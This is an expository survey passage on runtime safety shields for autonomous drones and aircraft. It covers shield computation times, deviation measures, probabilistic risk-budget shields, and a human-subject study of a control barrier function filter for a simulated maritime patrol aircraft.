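Humphrey and colleagues computed shields for the original map, a reduced version with 8 waypoints, and a 31-waypoint version that is essentially two copies of the original. The table shows some of their results. They split the rule about ground sensors into 5a and 5b, apparently one for each sensor. The recovery length is the number of steps within which the shield can recover if the planner's orders help.

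| Waypoints | Rules | States in the specification | Recovery (steps) | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 1, 4, 5a | 55 | 4 | 17 |
| 15 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3, 5a | 100 | 6 | 307 |
| 15 | 1, 6 | 115 | 7 | 690 |
| 31 | 1 | 32 | 6 | 122 |
| 31 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 38 | 6 | 238 |

Doubling the map lengthens recovery by only one step but makes the computation about ten times slower. The computation time depends on more than the number of states. The 31-waypoint map with 32 states takes much longer than the 8-waypoint map with 55 states, presumably because the program must check more possible waypoints at every step.

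These times are for an ordinary laptop processor. A wait of eleven and a half minutes before a mission is no great problem, but computing time matters more if the rules change during the flight, because the program has to compute a new shield when, for example, someone declares a new restricted zone. Computing the shield for the first three rules on the original map took 19 seconds.

None of the published runs includes all six rules. If each missing rule multiplies the number of states by the same factor as it does when combined with rule 1 alone, the full problem would have about 3,500 states, 30 times as many as the largest published run. The same method predicts the 100 states for rules 1, 2, 3 and 5a almost exactly, but its estimates for the smallest map are somewhat too high.

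In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of states in the specification, because the violation monitor may have to track any combination of them. Sixteen states have more than 65,000 combinations. Most never arise, which is why a specification with 115 states is feasible. A designer can reduce the number further by accepting the fail-safe mode of the first shields, because the monitor then stops tracking combinations after a second error during recovery.

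Later software is much faster on some problems. In *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, Pandya and Wakankar (2020) report that their tool took 1.3 seconds to produce a shield for a set of bus arbiter rules that had needed over an hour with the k-stabilizing method. The comparison is rough, since the older times come from unknown hardware and the new shield is not guaranteed to recover within k steps.

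All of this requires a finite number of states. Waypoints provide that, but in real flight positions and speeds are continuous. The winning region then can't in general be calculated exactly, because no algorithm can decide which states such a machine can reach. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that approximates the region by dividing the possible positions and speeds into cells and checking a finite number of points in each. This makes the process automatic, but the tool could miss a dangerous point between the ones it checks.

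### Measuring how far the shield deviates

Researchers often say that a shield should deviate "as little as possible", but they measure deviation in different ways. The deviation monitor of Humphrey and colleagues only checks whether the planner's waypoint and the shield's are the same. It ignores the purpose of the order and even which waypoints are equivalent under the rules. When the second ground sensor reports a target, a visit to any of locations 5 to 8 satisfies the rule. If the planner sends 5 and the shield sends 6, the drone can inspect the target just as well, but the monitor records the same deviation as if the drone had flown home.

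Another common measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of symbols differ. It suits circuits, whose outputs are separate on/off signals, but it makes little sense for waypoints. The drone's software encodes each waypoint as a four-digit binary number, so 12 is 1100. Waypoint 13 (1101) differs from it in one digit, 15 (1111) in two, and 11 (1011) in three, although all three are one flight from 12. Renumbering the map would also change the Hamming distances.

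Even for circuits, the correction that changes the fewest digits can be impossible to carry out. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an engine controller that must keep the relative error in the air-fuel mixture below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. An ordinary shield treats these limits as two unrelated yes/no statements. If the error exceeds both limits and the rules require it to be below 0.02, the smallest correction changes only that statement. The shield then requires an error that is below 0.02 but not below 0.2, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues first work out which combinations are impossible, then exclude them from the game used to compute the shield.

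They also found that a correction that satisfies the limits can still be poor. The looser limit allows any value between −0.2 and 0.2, so the software could make the signal jump to −0.19 when its recent values suggest something quite different. They therefore add a preference for smooth signals. A drone's operator would probably want speed and heading to change smoothly too.

The traffic lights from the previous section show that two reasonable measures of deviation can lead to different corrections. When the faulty controller commands green for both roads, a shield that changes as few lights as possible turns one red, but a shield that deviates for as few steps as possible turns both red.

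The original framework from 2015 left the choice of measure open. Könighofer and colleagues required only that the measured distance stay the same when the next outputs match and increase when they differ. Penalties like those that Bharadwaj and colleagues assign to replacements would meet this requirement, as long as every penalty is greater than zero. But the designer would have to choose the penalties before knowing what the operator will want to watch.

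### Fixed limits, single steps and longer horizons

Designers also differ on the period over which the shield should keep deviations low. The strictest version never allows more than k deviations in a row. This is usually impossible, because an operator who repeats a forbidden order more than k times forces the shield to deviate each time. A k-stabilizing shield without a fail-safe mode restarts the count at each error, so k limits how long it may deviate after the errors stop.

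A shield with a fixed recovery window suits isolated errors, but *DCSYNTH* (2017), a paper on a tool for computing controllers and shields, argues that it does not suit bursts of errors. A burst-error shield makes the smallest possible change at each step, regardless of what came before. It needs no limit k, but it does not account for whether a small change now will cause a larger one later. Pandya and Wakankar extend the idea by minimising the expected deviation over the current step and the next H steps, averaged over all possible inputs. With H = 0, this is the same as the burst-error shield.

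The approaches were compared on a rule illustrated with a drone entering enemy airspace. The drone must remain invisible until it reaches its target, and it must get there within five steps. Each shield was measured by how often its output matched the output it received.

| Shield | Steps without deviation |
|---|---|
| At most k deviations in a row, always | no such shield exists |
| Obeys the rule, no other constraint | 25% |
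| k-stabilizing, k = 3 | 60% |
| k-stabilizing, k = 1 | 71% |
| At most one deviation per error | 75% |
| Smallest change at each step (H = 0) | 83% |
| Smallest expected change over a longer horizon (H = 10) | 86% |

The unconstrained shield matches no better than chance, since two random on/off signals match any fixed pair of values a quarter of the time. Most of the improvement comes from minimising the change at each step. Looking ahead reduces deviations slightly further, from one step in six to one in seven. Once Pandya and Wakankar added the minimisation, every feasible version produced the same shield for a given horizon, whatever its limit on deviation.

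These figures come from a single rule and completely random inputs to the shield, whereas a real planner's decisions are mostly correct and follow from one another. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of measure matters, but it is of little use for estimating how often a shield would override a competent planner.

The horizon addresses a weakness of admissible shields, which may choose a correction because one unusual order would end the deviation quickly. A shield that averages over the possible orders would prefer a correction that works well after most of them. A designer with records of what operators order after an override could weight the average by how often each order occurs. But a good average doesn't guarantee a good result on any particular flight, so Pandya and Wakankar recommend combining it with a fixed limit where one exists.

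### When to interfere, and what to do instead

Cano Córdoba compares shields by the situations in which they interfere, without counting deviations. For a given planner, a shield's interference set contains every situation in which the shield would change at least one action the planner might choose. A situation here means the whole history of the mission up to that moment. A shield is "minimally correct" if it always enforces the rules and if, for every planner, its interference set contains only situations in which every other shield that enforces the rules would also interfere.

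For safety rules, such a shield exists whenever the rules can be obeyed. It allows exactly the actions that keep the game in the winning region, and it never interferes with a planner that already obeys the rules. The result also holds when position reports arrive late, if the shield is compared only with others that use the same late reports. However, the delay can make the game exponentially larger.

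For other kinds of rules, there may be no minimally correct shield. Suppose the drone must visit location 12 at least once. A shield that enforces this rule has to force the visit at some point, say step 100. But a planner that was going to visit at step 101 would have obeyed the rule by itself, so the shield interfered unnecessarily. If the shield waits until step 200, the same problem arises for planners that would have visited at step 201.

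The definition specifies when a shield should interfere but not what it should do instead. If the drone has to leave location 12, every exit that stays in the winning region is equally acceptable, whether or not the camera can see the target from there. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the definition gives every interference the same weight, and suggests weighting them differently when some matter more than others.

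Minimal correctness also does not ensure that the drone ever catches up with its planner. In the endless flight between locations 14 and 15, the planner always orders the drone to a waypoint it cannot reach directly, so any shield that enforces the rules would have to override every order. The drone could therefore fly the same loop under a minimally correct shield.

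## Rules that tolerate a small risk

The surveillance drone's six rules are absolute, and the program that computes its shield treats every possible failure as certain. This works well for a time limit but much less well for a rule like "never lose the drone", because a gust or a failed motor can bring down any drone. If every action carries some risk, the program deletes every state and no shield exists. If only some actions are free of risk, the shield permits only those. Suppose flying outside the ROZ is harmless, but each step inside it carries a 1% chance of losing the drone. A shield for the absolute rule would never let the drone enter, so the operator could never observe location 12.

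Designers can instead limit the probability of disaster over the whole mission, for example to 5%. The drone may then spend five steps in the zone, with a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%, but not six. Unlike the two-step limit, this rule caps the total exposure across all visits. The designer has to decide what period the limit covers, because a limit of 1% per flight can still leave an operator with a 63% chance of losing at least one drone in a hundred flights.

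### A model with probabilities

To enforce such a limit, the program needs the probability of each outcome. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each state that may follow an action. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions in this model, and it may include random choices. Here the operator and the planner together supply the policy.

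For every state s, the program computes the minimum risk V(s), which is the probability of disaster if the drone takes the safest available actions from then on. V is 1 in a disaster state. Elsewhere,

V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The usual method starts with V = 0 everywhere except in the disaster states and applies the equation repeatedly. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the values approach the right answer from below, so a program that stops early underestimates the danger. They use algorithms that give an upper bound instead.

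### Why judging each action separately fails

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes an early shield that tolerates some risk, tested on the game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse. Researchers now call it a delta-shield. It blocks an action if its risk is too many times higher than that of the safest action available at that moment. With δ = 0.5, it allows an action that is at most twice as risky as the safest. The shield calculates an action's risk by assuming that the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

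*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a delta-shield fails to keep total risk within a set limit. Retold for a drone, a flight has three legs and a risk limit of 20%. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take either a shortcut with a 10% chance of crashing or a harmless detour. The last leg carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19% with one shortcut and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% with both. A delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, because each shortcut, assessed separately, raises the risk only from 10% to 19%.

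A delta-shield can also be far too strict. If some action is completely safe, the minimum risk is zero and so is any multiple of it, so the shield blocks every risky action, just as the absolute rule did. An additive version, which allows a fixed increase in risk, avoids this problem but still evaluates each action separately.

A fixed threshold on the risk of each action can also let risk accumulate. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a current software tool in which the user sets such a threshold. If no action meets it, the shield permits the least dangerous ones. With a threshold of 5%, the shield would let the surveillance drone stay in the zone indefinitely, because one more step followed by an exit always carries a risk of only 1%, but the total risk would reach 26% after 30 steps.

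Local shields often look only a limited number of steps ahead (ten in the 2018 tests). In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this limit on a software agent that chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other brings a higher reward but may end in an accident. The shield's threshold was 5%. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the trained agent took the dangerous road and had an accident in 40.1% of runs. It had no accidents when the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead.

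### The drone that may take a risk at one of two sites

Heck and colleagues prove that, for a risk limit, there may be no shield that keeps the total risk below the limit and never interferes with a policy that already does so. For absolute rules, an equivalent shield exists whenever the rules can be obeyed.

In a drone version of the counterexample, an alarm sends the drone to site 1 or site 2, each with probability 0.5. At either site the planner can order a distant view, which is harmless, or a low pass, which is certain to destroy the drone. The probability of losing the drone must not exceed 0.5. The even split matters because if the alarm sent the drone to site 1 more than half the time, ordering a low pass only at that site would already break the limit.

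| Planner | Order at site 1 | Order at site 2 | Risk of losing the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low pass | Distant view | 0.5 |
| B | Distant view | Low pass | 0.5 |
| C | Low pass | Low pass | 1 |

Planners A and B are within the limit and C is not. Suppose the drone is at site 1 and the planner orders a low pass. The order could come from A or C, and nothing on this flight distinguishes them, because they differ only in what they would have ordered at site 2. If the shield blocks the low pass, it interferes with A, which is safe. If it allows the low pass, it has to block low passes at site 2, or C will lose the drone for certain. But B and C give the same order at site 2, so the shield would interfere with B, which is also safe.

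The limit applies to the average over all the ways the flight could go, but the shield observes only one of them, so more memory or computing power would not help. The argument does not depend on such extreme numbers, since Heck and colleagues prove it for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. If each low pass had a 2% chance of a crash and the limit were 1%, the drone could again take the risk at one site but not at both. The conflict disappears only when the limit is exactly zero, because the shield must then forbid both low passes, whatever the planner would have done elsewhere.

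### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield can still work if it makes an assumption about the branches it does not observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the planner would have taken the safest actions there. Whenever the planner does not choose the safest action, the shield multiplies the added risk by the probability that the flight would reach that point, and adds the result to a running total. The planner's budget is the risk limit minus the minimum risk at the start. Once a command would push the total over the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions.

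The pessimistic shield assumes that the planner would have chosen the worst possible command on every other branch. It adds up how much safer the actual commands have been than the worst ones, and permits a risk only when this total is large enough.

The order to monitor location 12 shows the difference. Suppose the mission lasts 30 steps, each step in the zone carries a 1% risk, and the limit is 5%. If the planner always orders the drone into the zone, the optimistic shield allows the first five steps there and then keeps the drone out for the remaining 25. The pessimistic shield keeps it out for the first 25 steps and lets it in for the last five. Both give a total risk of 4.9%, but an operator who expects the target to appear early would want the first, and one who expects it late would want the second. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

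The assumptions have worse consequences with the two sites. The optimistic shield allows the low pass at both sites because each pass uses exactly the budget of 0.5, so planner C always loses the drone. The pessimistic shield blocks the low pass at both sites, although a low pass at one of them would have been acceptable. In general, an optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy but may let the risk exceed the limit, while a pessimistic shield keeps the risk within the limit but may block safe policies.

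### Saturated shields

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these two. A saturated shield keeps the risk within the limit but could not allow any more policies without exceeding it. At least one such shield always exists, and there are usually many. For the two sites, each number p between 0 and 1 gives a saturated shield that lets a planner order the low pass with probability up to p at site 1 and up to 1 − p at site 2. (The paper's formula names the harmless action at the second site, apparently by mistake.) The risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

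With p = 1 the shield lets planner A through and blocks B, and with p = 0 it blocks A and lets B through. Setting p = 0.5 only helps planners that choose at random. The shield then blocks both A and B, because each orders the low pass every time the drone reaches that planner's preferred site.

Under a risk limit, therefore, no single safety layer is the least intrusive. All of these shields are equally safe, but each refuses some commands that the others allow. Someone has to choose which safe commands to refuse, and the risk calculation gives no reason to prefer site 1 to site 2. The operator may well have a reason, for instance if site 2 is more likely to hold the target. It is sensible to ask the operator before the flight, because the shield must already have a policy for site 2 by the time the drone is at site 1.

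No general algorithm computes a saturated shield, so Heck and colleagues approximate one gradually. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through the commands in a log of earlier flights, permitting each one if the worst total risk stays within the limit. The order of the log can therefore determine which risky actions are permitted, even if nobody intended it. If a low pass at site 1 comes first, the shield permits it and will always refuse the one at site 2. The designer can influence this by filtering out less useful commands before they use up the risk budget.

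An online version needs no log, because it adds permissions from each flight while the drone is in service, but it must wait until the flight ends to add them. If it could grant permissions immediately, the drone would get permission for a low pass at whichever site it reached, and planner C would again lose the drone every time. When permissions are updated only between flights, the first alarm for which the planner orders a low pass determines which site the operator may inspect closely from then on.

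### Risk and permissiveness in tests

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four simulated tasks. Two were drone deliveries with obstacles and a zone where the drone may collide with other drones. The table shows results on the smaller delivery map for a planner that pursues its task and ignores safety. Without a shield, its probability of crashing was 24.0%. Each cell gives the crash risk with the shield, then the share of the planner's commands that the shield allowed.

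| Risk limit | Absolute rule | Additive delta-shield | Built during operation | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 0.9%, 21% | 1.0%, 22% |
| 5% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% | 5.0%, 26% |
| 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |

The absolute rule blocked about four commands in five. A risk limit of 1% or 5% hardly changed this, so tolerating a small risk does not by itself give the operator much more freedom. At a limit of 20%, the shield built from a log allowed three times as many commands as the absolute rule and used all the permitted risk. The delta-shield allowed every command and exceeded the limit. In many of the tests, the delta-shield either behaved like the absolute rule or blocked nothing.

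However, the guarantee can mean blocking more commands. On the larger delivery map with a risk limit of 20%, the delta-shield allowed 92% of this planner's commands at a risk of 13.9%, while the shield built from a log allowed only 74%. But with a planner that chose at random on the same map, the delta-shield exceeded a 5% limit, reaching a risk of 10.1%. A designer can't tell in advance whether the delta-shield will stay within its limit.

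The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the absolute rule, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive delta-shield. Shields that ignored the history of the flight also did poorly in many cases. On the smaller map at a limit of 20%, such a shield allowed 24% of commands instead of 66%. Shields that kept the history were still fast enough, since even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second.

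### Letting the planner divide the budget

The impossibility result applies to shields that receive only the planner's commands. A planner that also signals its intended future behavior can avoid it. In the 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, each state comes with a risk budget, and with each action the planner proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield checks that the average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, does not exceed the current budget, and that no new budget is smaller than the minimum risk from its state.

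In the two-site example, the budget at take-off is 0.5. Planner A requests a budget of 1 at site 1 and 0 at site 2, which averages 0.5, and planner B requests the reverse. Planner C would need 1 at both sites, which averages 1, so the shield rejects it. The shield can therefore allow every policy that stays within the limit and no others. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues, because the shield now has the budgets for both sites before the drone reaches either one. But the planner has to choose how to divide the budget, which the shield could not do, and a planner that only sends waypoints cannot communicate that choice.

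*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler scheme that fixes a risk allowance for each step in advance, so that all the allowances together stay within the limit. A backup policy takes over whenever an action would exceed its step's allowance. This controls the total risk without any declarations, but it would refuse the low pass at both sites, because no allowance of 0.5 or less covers the certain loss of the drone.

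### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of these guarantees assume that the probabilities in the model are right. Someone has to estimate them from data, and rare accidents leave little data. If a drone has flown a manoeuvre 100 times without crashing, the standard 95% confidence interval still allows a crash probability of up to 3.6%. It takes nearly 370 flights without a crash to bring that upper limit below 1%.

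Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use such intervals directly in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield is designed for the worst probabilities within the intervals and divides the budget as in the 2025 method. The limit holds if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. In simulations, they compared this shield with one that treated the best single estimate of each probability as exact. With small and moderate amounts of data, the single-estimate shield often broke the limit, while the robust shield kept to it but earned less reward. The difference in reward shrank as the data grew. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

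The method also needs an assumption about events that have never occurred. No number of flights can prove that a failure is impossible, so the designer must either know in advance which outcomes can follow each action or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. The model could omit a failure rarer than that minimum.

The robust method collects its data in a simulator before the shield goes into use. Brorholt and colleagues study a system that has to learn the probabilities while it operates. In their example, the risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. The robust shield can prevent the system from ever finding out that the action is safe, because it treats an untried action much like a dangerous one.

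They therefore let the agent bypass the shield in 5% of its steps and try a random action. Without this, it tended to settle on the first acceptable route and miss better ones. Caution did not always improve safety. In a simulated task of avoiding another aircraft, the robust shield sometimes kept the agent on a mediocre route it knew well, when one it had hardly tried might have been safer. Their shield also checks each action against a local threshold without counting the risk already taken, so it does not guarantee a limit on risk for the whole mission. A drone over a real restricted zone could hardly make random moves to improve its estimates, so its designer has to rely on simulators and records of earlier flights.

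## A maritime patrol aircraft directed by an analyst

Shields choose among a limited number of waypoints, and their designers have tested them mostly on simulated planners. An aircraft's speed and heading vary continuously, and the person giving the orders may react to an intervention in ways no model includes. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues reported an experiment that included both continuous motion and human orders. In a flight simulator, 28 volunteers directed an automated aircraft past armed ships, with and without a safety filter.

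### The task and the two autopilots

Each volunteer played an intelligence analyst on board an aircraft that flew itself. They had to search a stretch of coast for hostile ships hidden among fishing boats and cargo ships. The aircraft had to get within sensor range of a ship to identify it, but it took damage inside the circular weapon zone around each hostile ship.

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a companion paper apparently on the same experiment, analyses data from 27 participants, of whom 22 had never flown an aircraft and only one had a pilot's licence. The team chose such people deliberately. In a presentation on the project, Agbeyibor (2024) argues that future crews may have no pilot training but will still have an understanding of the mission and the situation that the autopilot lacks, and so should be able to guide or override it.

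Under the "Waypoint" behaviour, the autopilot flew a fixed search pattern. The analyst could redirect the aircraft at any time by clicking on the map, and was responsible for keeping it out of the weapon zones. Under the "Collision Avoidance" behaviour, the autopilot planned a route around the zones, displayed it as a trail of green dots, and passed its steering commands through a safety filter. The analyst could still choose a new destination, but the filter limited how close the aircraft could fly to a hostile ship on the way.

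The low workload had 10 ships moving at 5 knots and a simple square search pattern. The high workload had 20 ships moving at 15 knots and a pattern of parallel sweeps. Each participant flew every combination, and the researchers varied the order to balance the effects of practice and fatigue.

The surveillance drone's planner lost track of the drone after an override. That could not happen here, because the flight controller steered from the aircraft's actual position towards the chosen waypoint. Once the zone was no longer in the way, the aircraft continued to its destination.

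### A barrier around each weapon zone

The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is in danger. For one hostile ship, the formula is

h = d² − R²,

where d is the distance from the aircraft to the ship and R is the radius of the weapon zone. The safe set consists of all positions where h is at least zero.

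To act before h reaches zero, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the zone, h is large and the aircraft may approach quickly. The permitted approach rate shrinks as the aircraft gets closer and reaches zero at the edge. If h starts at a positive value h₀, then after time t it is at least h₀e^(−αt), which is also positive. An aircraft that starts outside the zone therefore stays outside, provided it can always meet the condition.

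The flight controller proposes an input û, such as a velocity or a turn rate. The filter then finds the input u closest to û that meets the condition for every hostile ship, by minimising ‖u − û‖² over the inputs that do. This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve very quickly. If û already meets every condition, the filter returns it unchanged.

Suppose the aircraft is 10 kilometres west of a stationary hostile ship with a 6-kilometre weapon zone, so h = 100 − 36 = 64. To simplify the calculation, assume that the aircraft can change its velocity instantly. The analyst has chosen a waypoint to the north-east, and the controller proposes a speed of 4 kilometres per minute, with velocity components of 3.2 east and 2.4 north.

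Only the eastward part of the velocity brings the aircraft closer to the ship at that moment. It makes h fall by 2 × 10 × 3.2 = 64 per minute. With α = 0.5 per minute, h may fall by at most 32 per minute, so the filter has to intervene. The largest permitted eastward speed is 32 / 20 = 1.6 kilometres per minute. The permitted input closest to the original keeps the northward speed at 2.4 and reduces the eastward speed to 1.6, which slows the aircraft from 4 to about 2.9 kilometres per minute and turns it 19 degrees further north.

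The value of α determines how early this happens. The table shows the maximum speed, in kilometres per minute, at which the aircraft may approach the ship.

| Distance from the ship (km) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 6 (edge of the zone) | 0 | 0 |

With α = 1, the filter would have passed the original command unchanged. Both values keep the aircraft out of the zone, but the lower one makes it slow down or turn away much earlier. In either case the correction grows gradually, which may feel different from an abrupt takeover. *Safety with Agency* (2025) examines this contrast in motor racing.

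Engineers have also applied the method to faster aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses it in simulation to keep an aeroplane both away from other aircraft and inside a boundary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its use on an F-16 test jet.

### Damage, time and scores

With few ships, the participants took almost no damage under either behaviour. With many ships, when the analysts were busiest, damage increased under the Waypoint behaviour, but the Collision Avoidance filter kept it low on most flights.

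Missions took longer with the filter, by as much as 20% according to a later paper from the group. Participants blamed the aircraft's wide turns, slow responses and inflexible search pattern. A few repeatedly overrode the pattern because they preferred to choose their own. Several complained that the aircraft did not turn at once towards a point they had clicked. It was physically unable to, but the display drew a straight line to the new waypoint. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest showing the curved path instead.

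They combined damage and time into a single score,

score = (2 − D/Dmax − T/Tmax) / 2,

where D is the damage on a flight, T is its duration, and Dmax and Tmax are the highest values for any participant. A flight without damage that took half the maximum time scores 0.75. The formula gives damage and time equal weight, and on that basis the filter came out ahead. But the researchers themselves say that safety is the ultimate priority when people are on board, while speed may matter more for an uncrewed aircraft. The worst flight also sets the scale for damage, so one disaster makes everyone else's damage look small.

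Scores also varied less when the filter was used. The next table gives the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores.

| Workload | Waypoint | Collision Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| High | 0.163 | 0.057 |

Under the high workload, the filter reduced the spread by almost two thirds. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that the filter assures a minimum quality even from the least skilled operator, but their measure of spread can't support this because it ignores the worst quarter of the flights, six or seven out of 27. They chose that measure because a few extreme results distorted the usual ones. A navy that wants to know how badly a new recruit might do needs to look at the worst flights.

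### When the program has no solution

Filter failures caused some of the worst flights. Under the high workload, the quadratic program sometimes found no input that met all the conditions. The autopilot gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into a weapon zone unless the analyst noticed and rerouted it.

Agbeyibor and colleagues describe these as a few instances. However, their chart of damage for this condition shows five outliers that they attribute to the filter's failure, and it omits five others, more than two standard deviations from the mean, for which they give no cause. If each participant flew the condition once, filter failures damaged the aircraft on at least 18% of these flights. The filter may also have failed on flights where the analyst steered away in time.

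The program can fail even when the aircraft has a safe way out. Suppose the aircraft has orders to hold its position midway between two hostile ships, each with a 6-kilometre zone. The ships approach from the west and the east at 15 knots, or 0.46 kilometres per minute. With α = 0.5, this is the fastest closing speed that the filter permits at a distance of 7 kilometres. Once the ships are closer than that, no input can satisfy both conditions, because the condition for the western ship requires the aircraft to move east and the condition for the eastern ship requires it to move west.

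Flying north doesn't solve the problem for the program, because at that instant it changes neither distance. Yet it would be an excellent escape. The aircraft is still almost a kilometre outside both zones, and at 4 kilometres per minute it would be gone before they reached it. (The figures in both examples are illustrative and do not come from the study.)

If the ships were stationary and the aircraft could stop instantly, the program would always have a solution while the aircraft was outside the zones, because stopping would leave every distance unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, criticizes some published demonstrations for using only simple machines like this, which stay safe if they do nothing. For other machines, a formula like h is only a candidate until the designer shows that, everywhere in the safe set, some input within the machine's limits meets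 the condition.

The simulated patrol aircraft was harder to control than the one in the examples. Its inputs changed its speed and heading gradually, so it could be outside a zone but already moving too fast to turn away in time. A formula based only on distance doesn't capture this. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan describe one remedy, which is to replace h with h + cḣ, where c is a positive number. The new formula's value is lower when the aircraft is approaching the zone quickly, so the filter reacts to speed as well as distance.

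Agbeyibor and colleagues required the zones to be far enough apart that only one condition would restrict the aircraft at a time, so that the program would have a solution. This is much less likely to hold with more ships, because 10 ships form 45 pairs and 20 ships form 190. Faster ships also leave the aircraft less time to get out of the way. The analyst was therefore a poor backup for the filter, because the filter failed in the same conditions that kept the analyst busy.

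A different value of α can help. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) point out that when a machine's inputs are limited, parameters like α affect both how cautious the filter is and whether the program has a solution. They propose adjusting these parameters during operation. In the example with two ships, α = 1 would delay the failure until the ships were 6.5 kilometres away, but the aircraft would then have less room to escape.

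The filter also needs a fallback for when the program fails. In the drone filter of Llanes and colleagues, a backup controller takes over if there is no solution. Samuel Coogan worked on both this filter and the maritime study, but the maritime paper describes no such fallback. The drone filter also makes failure less likely by adjusting the drone's commands so that the backup manoeuvre would still end in a safe region. In tests with two small drones, the whole calculation ran 100 times per second.

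The choice of backup depends on the situation. In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan have the drone slow down and return to its current position, which they assume is safe. This is reasonable among fixed obstacles but not near hostile ships, because a ship can move its weapon zone over the waiting aircraft. The patrol aircraft would need a manoeuvre that takes it away from the ships, and the filter would have to check that its escape route remained open.

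A designer can also plan for the first barrier to fail. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) describes an outer layer that represents the desired level of safety and an inner failsafe layer that must hold even if the machine breaches the outer one. For the patrol aircraft, the outer boundary might be two kilometres beyond the weapon zone, so an aircraft that crossed it would use up some of that margin before it risked damage.

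Even without any of this, a warning would have been useful. In the example, the program fails when the zones are still a kilometre away on either side. If the aircraft held its position, the zones would take about two minutes to reach it, long enough for an analyst to choose a new waypoint. If it flew straight towards a zone at full speed from the same distance, it would reach the zone in only 15 seconds.

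### Whether the analysts relied on the filter too much

Agbeyibor and colleagues describe the failure to reroute the aircraft as over-reliance. The analysts had come to expect the autopilot to avoid the zones, so they did not step in when it stopped doing so. Similar effects are common. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab reports that higher levels of autonomy in its simulated missions with several drones reduced stress and workload and improved performance, but could make people complacent.

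However, the maritime experiment can't distinguish over-reliance from overload. The paper does not report how many analysts noticed a failure or how long they took to react. Those who noticed had to steer a sluggish aircraft out of danger. The designers intended analysts to leave avoidance to the autopilot, and nothing on the display distinguished an aircraft that was about to turn away from a zone from one whose filter had failed.

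The main evidence that attention suffered is a test of situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around the aircraft and what is likely to happen next. Participants answered one question after each flight. Under the high workload, 70.3% (19 of 27) answered correctly with the Waypoint behaviour and 44.4% (12 of 27) with Collision Avoidance. Under the low workload, the behaviour made no difference.

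But the questions differed between the flights. After the Waypoint flight with many ships, the example question is how many red (hostile) targets appeared, and the researchers accepted a count that was off by one. After the Collision Avoidance flight, it is which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. An analyst has to find the hostile ships to do the job, but doesn't need to know which quarter was emptiest. The second question may also have been harder, although a guess among four quarters would be right 25% of the time.

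The statistics can't correct for this. The companion paper reports a p-value of 0.014 for the difference, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. A simple comparison of 19 with 12 correct answers gives about 0.05, so the strength of the result depends on the statistical model. Either test shows only that the scores differ, and the cause could be the autopilot, the question or both. A single question also reveals little about what someone noticed during a flight, and neither of the two used here was about whether the aircraft was heading for a weapon zone.

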